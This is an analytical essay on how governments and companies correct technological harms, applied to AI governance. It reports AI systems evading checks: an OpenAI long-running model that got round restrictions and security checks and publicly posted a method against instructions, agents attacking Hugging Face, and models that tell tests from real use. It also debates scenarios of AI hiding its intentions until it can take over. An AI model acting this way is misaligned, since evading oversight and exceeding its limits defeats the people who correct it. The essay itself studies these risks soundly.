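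Some of the delay is just waiting. The head of OSHA typically serves for about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes, and new heads tend to change priorities. The rule on repetitive strain occupied nearly 50 full-time staff, and work on other standards suffered. Nobody seems to know why the scaffold rule took 19 years. A GAO official said in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that the reasons were not documented anywhere.

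Europe's postponement has at least two explanations. The Commission argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards they needed were late. Ojanen and colleagues see the Commission's proposals to loosen digital rules as a response to growing geopolitical competition. Both explanations are plausible, and late standards make it easier for governments to give in to competitive pressure.

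### Deciding before the evidence is firm

If collecting evidence takes years, governments could decide with less of it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

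The report comes out about once a year. In the year before the second edition, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. A legislator who relies on the previous edition therefore has information that is at least one and a half doublings out of date.

Collingridge warned that technologies become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues worry that rules do too, and OSHA's early history supports their concern. When Congress created the agency, it gave OSHA two years to adopt existing industry standards without public comment, and OSHA adopted them in bulk. Forty years later the vast majority had not changed, despite big advances in machinery and equipment. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule that took only 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for over 400 substances. A court struck it down in 1992 because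 OSHA had not made the case for each substance separately.

Waiting makes more sense if better evidence is coming. For AI this is uncertain. Further testing may not show whether a model is dangerous, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

AI companies have sometimes acted without firm evidence. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under OSHA's rules, someone would first have had to establish a significant risk. If a safeguard turns out to be unnecessary, the company can remove it from the next version. A government should likewise need less evidence for a measure it can easily undo than for one that will last forty years. In practice, OSHA had to support even a six-month emergency standard with evidence that satisfied a court.

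### The case for taking time

Defenders of OSHA's process told GAO that it is deliberately slow so that the agency can weigh protection for workers against the burden on employers. They can point out that courts or Congress completely overturned two of the 58 standards, and that OSHA had hurried both. The rule on exposure limits took 15 months, and OSHA finished the rule on repetitive strain within a year of proposing it, though after years of preliminary work.

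The failure of two rushed standards suggests that haste was to blame, but four other standards took less than two years from start to finish, and neither Congress nor the courts threw any of them out entirely. The two that failed were also unusually broad, which may have mattered more than the haste.

Acting quickly on a false alarm can do harm too. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it after people sued, claiming it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claim, and US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Pregnant women in the United States had gone thirty years without an approved drug for morning sickness.

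The EU's slowness in passing the AI Act had one clear benefit. A law passed within a year of the proposal would have had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to start again after ChatGPT. Still, a quick law followed by a quick amendment might have been in force sooner than the law they eventually passed.

Deliberation also gives a decision legitimacy. Companies and workers who have been heard are more likely to accept a rule they dislike, and less likely to spend years fighting it in court. In Illinois, the technology industry group TechNet objected that SB 315 would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements. Legislators heard the objection before the vote, when they could still change the bill.

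These are reasons to spend time deliberating, but only part of the delay is deliberation, and a rule gains no legitimacy from waiting while officials work on something else. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of OSHA's 58 standards. Those nine averaged 55 months, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100. The comparison isn't clean, because Congress excused at least three of the nine from some procedures and may have picked cases where the need was obvious.

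### When governments act quickly

Governments sometimes decide much faster than this. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. That December, British and then American regulators authorised a vaccine against it. The US Food and Drug Administration took three weeks to decide on the manufacturer's application.

The regulators still had evidence from that vaccine's main trial, in which more than 40,000 people took part. Much of the speed came from overlapping steps that normally happen one after another. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and American regulators announced in June what results they would require. Researchers had already spent years working on related viruses and on the technique behind the vaccine. A 2004 law let the regulators authorise a product in an emergency without waiting for full approval.

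The epidemic also sped up vaccine research. Researchers can't compare the vaccinated and control groups in a trial until enough participants have fallen ill, and this took only months because the virus was spreading so widely. Lockdowns were still needed to slow the epidemic in the meantime.

Legislatures can be quick too. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for the financial system on 3 October, four days after the House of Representatives had voted it down. The plan was to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced it would buy shares in the banks instead, which it could do without a new law because Congress had given it such wide powers. A less panicked legislature would have been reluctant to grant them.

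In both crises, the damage was obvious and growing daily. It also helped that the companies most directly affected wanted the government to act. Vaccine makers were asking for permission to sell, and banks needed the money. OSHA's emergency standards, by contrast, imposed costs on companies, which gave them a strong reason to sue. Most proposals to restrict AI are more like OSHA's standards in this respect, so the vaccine record is a poor guide to how fast a government could restrict a frontier model.

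Regulators can impose restrictions quickly, however, if they already have the knowledge and the legal power before an emergency starts. By the time of GAO's report, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, OSHA's counterpart for mines, had issued five emergency standards since 1987, and nobody had challenged any of them in court. It regulates only one industry, and its inspectors know that industry well because they visit every mine at least twice a year. Judges also apply a more lenient test to its standards.

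Existing law affects private companies in the same way. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement, because copyright law required it, but left up those reported as privacy violations.

Companies also sometimes correct a problem before the government decides anything. In the 2000s, investigators linked diacetyl, a butter flavouring, to severe and irreversible lung disease in workers at microwave popcorn factories. Manufacturers responded by improving ventilation, using less diacetyl and switching to other ingredients. These changes made it harder for OSHA to argue that an emergency standard was necessary, and the agency did not issue one. By 2012, evidence was mounting that other flavouring ingredients might also be hazardous,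 and OSHA had still not proposed a standard for diacetyl.

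## Why a late decision may no longer work

After a government decides to restrict a technology, people still have to rebuild factories, replace machines or learn to work differently, and the harm may continue for years while they do. These last two steps of the correction loop, acting and taking effect, took about half a century for leaded petrol.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which the fuel ignites unevenly. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after handling the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales.

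Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. By then, he said, many cars would run on nothing else. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men in Ohio and reported in 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban. It also asked for longer studies because the damage might take years to appear. Sales resumed, and industry paid for most of the later research.

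Robert Kehoe led much of that research. He was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl and its parent companies funded. He found lead in people with no unusual exposure and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. He put the danger threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood; US health authorities now recommend following up children at 3.5. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe's "normal" levels were typical only of a polluted world, and perhaps a hundred times higher than natural ones.

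American regulators issued their first mandatory limits on lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after Henderson's warning, and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country where filling stations sold leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, 48 years after the first American limits.

### Entrenchment

Henderson was right about the cars. Engineers designed engines for high-octane leaded fuel, and the valves of many older cars wore out faster without the lead. Drivers keep cars for a decade or more, so filling stations went on selling leaded petrol long after they had an alternative.

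In the United States, catalytic converters helped to get rid of leaded petrol. Manufacturers fitted them to most cars from the 1975 model year to meet limits on other pollutants, and because lead ruins the converters, the car industry now needed unleaded petrol. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that people who want a harmful activity controlled often fail in their first attempt or two, but that their chances improve with time. As the activity grows, it becomes harder to argue that it is too small to matter, and engineers find cheaper remedies. Entrenchment can therefore weaken with time, though that did not help children whom lead had already harmed.

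AI has spread much faster than the car did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025, and the company's chief executive reported 800 million that October. Anthropic (2026) announced that the accounting firm KPMG is giving more than 276,000 staff access to Claude. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT and Claude for a nominal $1.

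These figures measure access more than dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can stop tomorrow. A better measure of dependence would be how long an organisation needs to return to its old output without the tool, but few have tried to find out. The software company that tripled its pull requests could cancel its AI subscriptions in a day, but its programmers would have to maintain a lot of code that no person had reviewed.

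Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that lock-in often depends less on a technology's merits than on sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. American railways once used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the adoption of a single standard. Getting every company to switch at the same time was harder than moving the rails. In 1886, railways across the South moved about 11,500 miles of track to nearly the standard gauge in two days, after agreeing on the date and preparing for months.

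### Large scale

Collingridge found that large technologies were especially hard to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he studied nuclear power, the space shuttle, system-built tower blocks and big irrigation schemes, looking for long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. If such a project turns out to be a mistake, its owners have already spent the money and need years to build an alternative.

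The data centres that train and run frontier models have all these features. They need enormous numbers of specialised chips and, in many places, new power lines. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

Investment on this scale can also help create the demand that justifies it. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle" and described it in electricity supply. Planners feared shortages more than waste, so they built enough capacity to meet high forecasts. Consumers then used more because supply was plentiful, which made the forecasts appear correct. An AI company with idle chips has a similar reason to encourage use, by cutting prices or adding AI features to products people already use. Rising use is therefore poor evidence that the original forecast was right, though much of the demand for AI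 is surely genuine.

A data centre is more flexible than a dam in that it can run almost any model, so a developer can replace a faulty model and keep the building. The investment becomes an obstacle when a government wants to restrict AI as a whole, because lenders, suppliers and local workers would lose money. However, inspectors can find a few huge sites more easily than thousands of small ones.

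### The cost of acting alone

An oil company that stopped adding lead to its petrol in 1930 would have had to spend more on refining or sell petrol that made its customers' engines knock. Later regulations removed most of this disadvantage by applying to its competitors as well. AI developers still largely lack rules that bind all of them, so a developer that held back alone would be at a similar disadvantage.

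Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how this can affect a promise. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the underlying pledge to stop training a model past a threshold unless the company could be certain that it would be safe.

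The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone because of a "collective action problem".

Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the total risk. If one of them halves its own risk, the total falls by only a tenth, but that developer alone faces delays and loses customers. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses alone could even make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

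This may be true, but every developer can say it about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also assumes that few competitors or governments would follow the example. Anthropic's own history is somewhat more encouraging. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first version, and that it introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But it expects the next levels to be much harder, and cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

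Anthropic's two further reasons are that governments have been slow to act on AI safety and that its own thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

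Outside reactions were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that it promised to match competitors' safeguards when they work better and cost about the same. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, though he would rather it did so openly than quietly.

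By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Being able to fix a policy within weeks is what Collingridge recommended. But competitors can't rely much on a promise that is easy to change, and some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. Acting alone is still sometimes feasible, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training later in 2026 after incidents with their own models.

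### Experts who control the evidence

Kehoe was so influential partly because hardly anyone else had the data or the money to challenge him. Collingridge called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". Genus and Stirling list it alongside two related problems: some interests can afford far more expertise than others, and secrecy rules protect key facts from criticism. Collingridge also thought experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the organisations that commission their work.

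This can happen even when the experts are honest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch. Because fishing is profitable, political pressure favours the higher estimates, and the fleet catches too many.

AI has no single dominant expert like Kehoe. Jedlička notes that well-known researchers such as Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hold very different views about its dangers. The "Kehoe problem" is more likely to arise with evidence about particular models, because the company that sells a model usually knows most about it and decides what information to release.

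Anthropic's new policy addresses part of this by requiring a public report on risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, a public review by outside experts who have seen nearly all of the unredacted report. That is much better than the arrangement with Kehoe, although Anthropic chooses the reviewers. The policy also anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these risk assessments, and that people would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

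### Three degrees of reversibility

How much a late decision can achieve also depends on what people are trying to reverse.

| What people want to reverse | Who has to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model on its developer's servers | The developer | Days |
| A model with published weights | Everyone who has a copy | No reliable end point |
| A social or political change caused by AI | Many people and institutions | Years or generations, if it is possible |

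OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is an example of a fast correction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By the next day, free users had the earlier version back and paying users were due to get it within hours, according to *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI attributed the problem partly to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

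The whole loop took about four days, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. This was possible because the flattery was obvious in ordinary conversations, so people complained at once. It was also possible because one company could make the decision, it still had the previous version, and hardly anyone had built anything around the new one. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to some patients could have stayed in use for much longer. The rollback also restored only the model and did not undo what users had done on its encouragement.

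Even a hosted model can become hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were so attached to the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to copy. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone switch. People can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards. Most users will probably move to newer models in time, but those who want the dangerous behaviour have a reason to keep the old one. Publication does help correction in one way, because outside researchers can examine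 the model without the developer's permission.

Social changes can outlast the AI models that caused them. Suppose hospitals stop training radiologists because they expect AI to read all scans. If the AI proves unreliable ten years later, the hospitals can switch it off in an afternoon, but training a new radiologist takes more than a decade. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for cases where people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, sometimes before the machines can do the work.

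### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future through a series of such changes, even if no AI system seized power and no single advance was dramatic.

They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these systems need people. Roughly 60% of US national income pays for labour, and governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

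If AI does most of the work, this need disappears. Each step towards that point makes sense to whoever takes it. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand decisions over to AI, much as it pushed share traders to automate. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next step easier.

Attempts to fix one system may weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people can still buy food. But they then depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

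People might see little reason for alarm while this was happening, because the economy could grow quickly and public services could improve. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who relied on wages as a warning sign would see good news for much of the time available to act.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that this process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". CFCs damaged the ozone layer but did not weaken the governments that banned them. Here the harm is that people lose the votes, wages and jobs they would use to correct it, so response time would grow as the intervention window shrank. A country could restrict AI on its own, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose citizens had the least influence. They concede that nobody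 has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing all this.

One objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, will have powerful AI to help them, and will have an enormous incentive to act if everyone is losing influence. It therefore recommends leaving most of the work until later.

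The essay also argues that some people would probably keep their influence. People would still own the AI systems and receive the profits, and governments could tax any income that went to the systems. Unless AI seriously fails to do what its owners want, the more likely result is that a few people end up with most of the power. They could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay's rough guess is that total human disempowerment with well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI.

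This is a good objection to the claim about all of humanity, but it offers little comfort to most people. If only a few dozen leaders can still change course, correction depends on whether those leaders consider the outcome a mistake.

The essay also makes the best case it can for the opposing view, and describes that case as more convincing than expected. It presents a scenario in which about twenty companies and several rival blocs compete, and people adopt beliefs that justify whatever is profitable. They come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and dismiss studies showing that these systems mislead them. Extra time would then help little, because few people would want to use it to correct course.

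Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the resistance that disruptive technology usually provokes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

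Jedlička is probably right that people will resist. Resistance is a form of detection, since governments can learn from it that something is wrong, but it does not guarantee a remedy. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he thinks serious social conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of human power would need correcting at all, since it might be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But other people benefited from that loss, so the comparison works only if the AI systems that gain power have interests that matter morally or use their power well.

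Nobody can settle these disputes with data yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how hard laws are for people to understand. Measuring these regularly would make it safer to respond later, because people would not have to rely on wages and economic growth for a warning.

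## Correcting by trial and error, and the conditions it needs

People made most technologies safe by using them, seeing what went wrong and changing the next version. Engineers learned to build boilers, bridges and aircraft largely from the ones that failed. In the 20th century, several writers developed this practice into a theory of how a society should make decisions when it cannot foresee the results. Collingridge based much of his advice on their work.

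### From Popper to Wildavsky

Karl Popper argued for trial and error in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote against plans to redesign whole societies. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance, and compares the results with what it expected. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, so it learns little from its mistakes.

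The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials mostly work this way. They cannot list every option and consequence, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Genus and Stirling note that Lindblom's incrementalism also depends on the people a policy affects, who keep objecting and adjusting to one another. This gives officials a way of finding errors that Popper's engineer lacks, because people harmed by a policy will complain even if no expert is looking for errors.

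Collingridge concluded that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. He later argued that learning by trial and error requires several interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Sharing power this way would expose more mistakes, but OSHA's experience suggests it would also slow the response.

Plain trial and error is too dangerous when a single error could be catastrophic. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled such risks and found that regulators often used a more careful version. The regulators began with stricter precautions than the evidence required, tested for the worst dangers, and adjusted the rules as results came in. The first federal guidelines on genetic engineering, from 1976, required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. Officials relaxed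 the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Morone and Woodhouse came to call this approach "intelligent trial and error".

Aaron Wildavsky worried more about excessive caution. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked the principle of "trial without error", under which nobody may try something until they have shown it is harmless. Blocking a new drug prevents its side effects but also the cures it could bring. Wildavsky accepted that people should guard against dangers they can predict, but he thought they would do better to prepare for unpredictable ones by investing in resilience, the ability to recover from harm.

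### What has to go right

The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued in *No Moral Nukes* (1980) that trial and error is appropriate only if errors are small and people recognise them quickly. He thought nuclear power failed on both counts. Following a mistake through to a better next version gives a somewhat longer list of conditions:

- People can see the error.
- They survive it and are still able to respond.
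- They can trace it to its cause.
- The lesson arrives before the next large step.
- The lesson still applies to the next version.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, eventually met all of these conditions. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers made dozens of modifications to deal with possible ones, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it burst, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. This was four years before the Boeing 707 entered service, and the lesson applied to the 707 too because any pressurised metal cabin can suffer from fatigue.

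Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. Society easily survived putting lead in petrol, but the harm was so gradual that people learned very little from the experience.

### Two effects of faster iteration

Releasing new versions more often gives people more chances to learn each year. But if learning from a version takes a fixed time, more new versions may also come out before people have finished learning from it.

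Suppose it takes eight months to find out what is wrong with a version and how to fix it. The table shows, in two cases, how much more capable the first version with the fix will be than the version in which the problem was found. In the first case, each release is 50% more capable than the last. In the second, capability grows fivefold a year, however often the company releases.

| Release interval | Trials a year | First release that can use the lesson | Gap if each release adds 50% | Gap if capability grows fivefold a year |
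|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | next | 1.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 6 months | 2 | second after | 2.3 times | 5.0 times |
| 3 months | 4 | third after | 3.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 months | 6 | fourth after | 5.1 times | 2.9 times |

A company that takes steps of the same size more often gets more lessons, but has to apply each one to a much more capable system. Dividing the same yearly progress into smaller steps also gives more lessons, and it narrows the gap in capability between the system a lesson comes from and the system it is applied to. That gap cannot fall below a factor of 2.9, because capability grows that much in the eight months learning takes. Only faster learning or slower development would reduce it further.

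The company also needs more researchers. It has a release every three months and each study lasts eight months, so two or three studies are always running at once.

American utilities scaled up nuclear reactors faster than they could learn from running them. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each, when the largest commercial reactor running in the country produced less than 300. Utilities had many reactors on order before anyone had operated one of that size.

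In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They conclude that institutions that learn by trial and error over human lifetimes would be too slow. This conclusion depends on a forecast that may be wrong, but the table suggests that trial and error becomes difficult even at much lower speeds.

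### Releasing models in order to learn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, presents the release of AI models as a safety measure. OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap to world-changing AI, and in 2019 it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and holds that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this policy of "iterative deployment", real use reveals threats that laboratory tests miss, and society has time to adapt.

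OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might restrict it to trusted users or release only the technologies the model had helped develop.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes the company's description of the GPT-2 launch, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, which Brundage regards as an early example of iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can be much more cautious than OpenAI's account of its past implies and still learn from its releases.

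OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one complete correction. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept going where earlier models had stopped, and it sometimes got round restrictions in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

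This is good evidence that trial and error can work within one company when few people have access and somebody is watching. However, one of the failures could not be undone. The model had publicly posted a faster way to train a small language model, although it had been told to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had seen the method and used it to set new records. This did no harm, but dangerous information would have been just as impossible to take back.

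OpenAI published this account on the day it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Its monitors had not covered those tests, so a lesson learned in time still has to reach every team that needs it.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that trial and error will fail when it matters most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They distinguish the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals from the time after, when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". In their view, developers have to align the AI (make its goals match what people want) before it becomes that powerful, and then hope that the alignment lasts.

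*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the idea of a "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by having him pretend to be the dictator of a town. He may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

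*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds examples from spaceflight. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked and built up over eleven months without gravity, which no test on Earth could fully reproduce. The Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive software updates, so its engineers could correct mistakes. But in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

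The disagreement with OpenAI concerns every condition for trial and error:

| Condition | OpenAI's view | Yudkowsky and Soares's view |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are visible | Use reveals failures that tests miss | An AI that plans to take over has reason to behave well until it can win |
| Errors are survivable | Developers can restrict a model that becomes too risky | Nobody recovers from the first serious failure of a superintelligence |
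| Errors are traceable | Constant testing gives a deeper understanding of models | Developers understand AI far less well than engineers understand spacecraft |
| Lessons arrive in time | Capability grows steadily, so people can adapt | Steady growth may still leave too little time to rebuild the defences |
| Lessons still apply | Each system teaches developers about the next | A weak system cannot show how a strong one behaves once it can win |

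A comment on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes a shortage of time from a shortage of tries. If an asteroid is a year away, people can launch a mission to deflect it and launch another if the first fails, so working faster gives them more attempts. If their only defence is a shield close to the Earth, they cannot test it until the asteroid arrives, however quickly they build it. If superintelligence is like the second case, responding faster would help people to prepare but would not give them a second attempt.

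### Replies to the one-try argument

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that no single moment separates a safe period from a deadly one. He expects AI to master hacking, biology and other dangerous skills at different times, while people gradually hand over more control. He grants that if AI systems throughout the world's infrastructure all turned malicious at once, they could perhaps cause human extinction. But he thinks any tendency to pursue hidden goals would have caused larger and larger accidents before then, so if humanity failed, it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

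Yudkowsky replies that gradual change does not remove the problem. The Mars Observer probe travelled to Mars continuously and still failed. A commenter on Barak's essay gives a clearer example, in which an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day and the AI will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Its power grows smoothly, but people see perfect behaviour for 22 days and then an attempted takeover on the 23rd.

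Barak answers that this requires AI systems to hide their intentions perfectly, and current systems do nothing perfectly. Many copies from several companies would be running, and some would misjudge their chances and get caught. The systems would also have to care enough about the success of future models to wait for them. Current evidence supports him on this point. The long-running OpenAI model wrote openly that it was trying to get round a security check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed the attack mostly in plain English. But this is weaker evidence that much more capable systems will also be bad at hiding their intentions.

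Other critics accept that there may be a final, untestable step but think developers can learn enough about it from weaker systems. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and trial and error. They also quote Sam Marks, another researcher, who suggests that AI may start deceiving people before it can do so well, which would give developers some chances to practise. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier objects that the one-try argument assumes today's AI is too different from superintelligence for current work to matter. *Contra Collier on IABIED* responds that a failed takeover by a weaker AI would be informative but would not give people experience with an AI that can succeed.

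Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss spacecraft and reactors that failed but not the many that worked. The Moon landing is a useful example for such critics. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except the landing itself, descending to about 15 kilometres above the surface, and two months later Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt. But NASA's engineers knew the physics of the remaining 15 kilometres, and nobody has an equivalent theory of how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable.

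Yudkowsky claims that experience with weaker AI will not be enough, not that it is useless. The dispute is therefore about how much of that experience carries over to stronger AI, which neither side can quantify. Yudkowsky's examples show that preparation can fall short, but not how far short it will fall for AI. An advantage of Barak's view is that researchers can test part of it now by checking whether a method that works on one model still works on a larger one, although they cannot run the same check on a model that could defeat them.

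### Warning shots

Barak's hope depends on people responding to the accidents he expects. An accident that reveals a larger danger while people can still act is often called a warning shot. Transformer's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares think there might not be a warning shot before superintelligence.

Some accidents lead to rapid correction. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans within weeks, because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety. The deaths were sudden, and doctors could trace them to one product. Congress also had a remedy ready, because it had been considering a drug safety bill since 1933. In June 1938 it passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

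The space shuttle's near misses had the opposite effect. From 1981 onward, engineers found damage to the rubber seals of its booster rockets after several flights. The shuttle came home safely each time, and NASA gradually accepted the damage as a normal risk. In January 1986 a seal failed in cold weather and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance". Engineers saw the warnings and knew which part was at fault, but every safe return made the problem look less serious.

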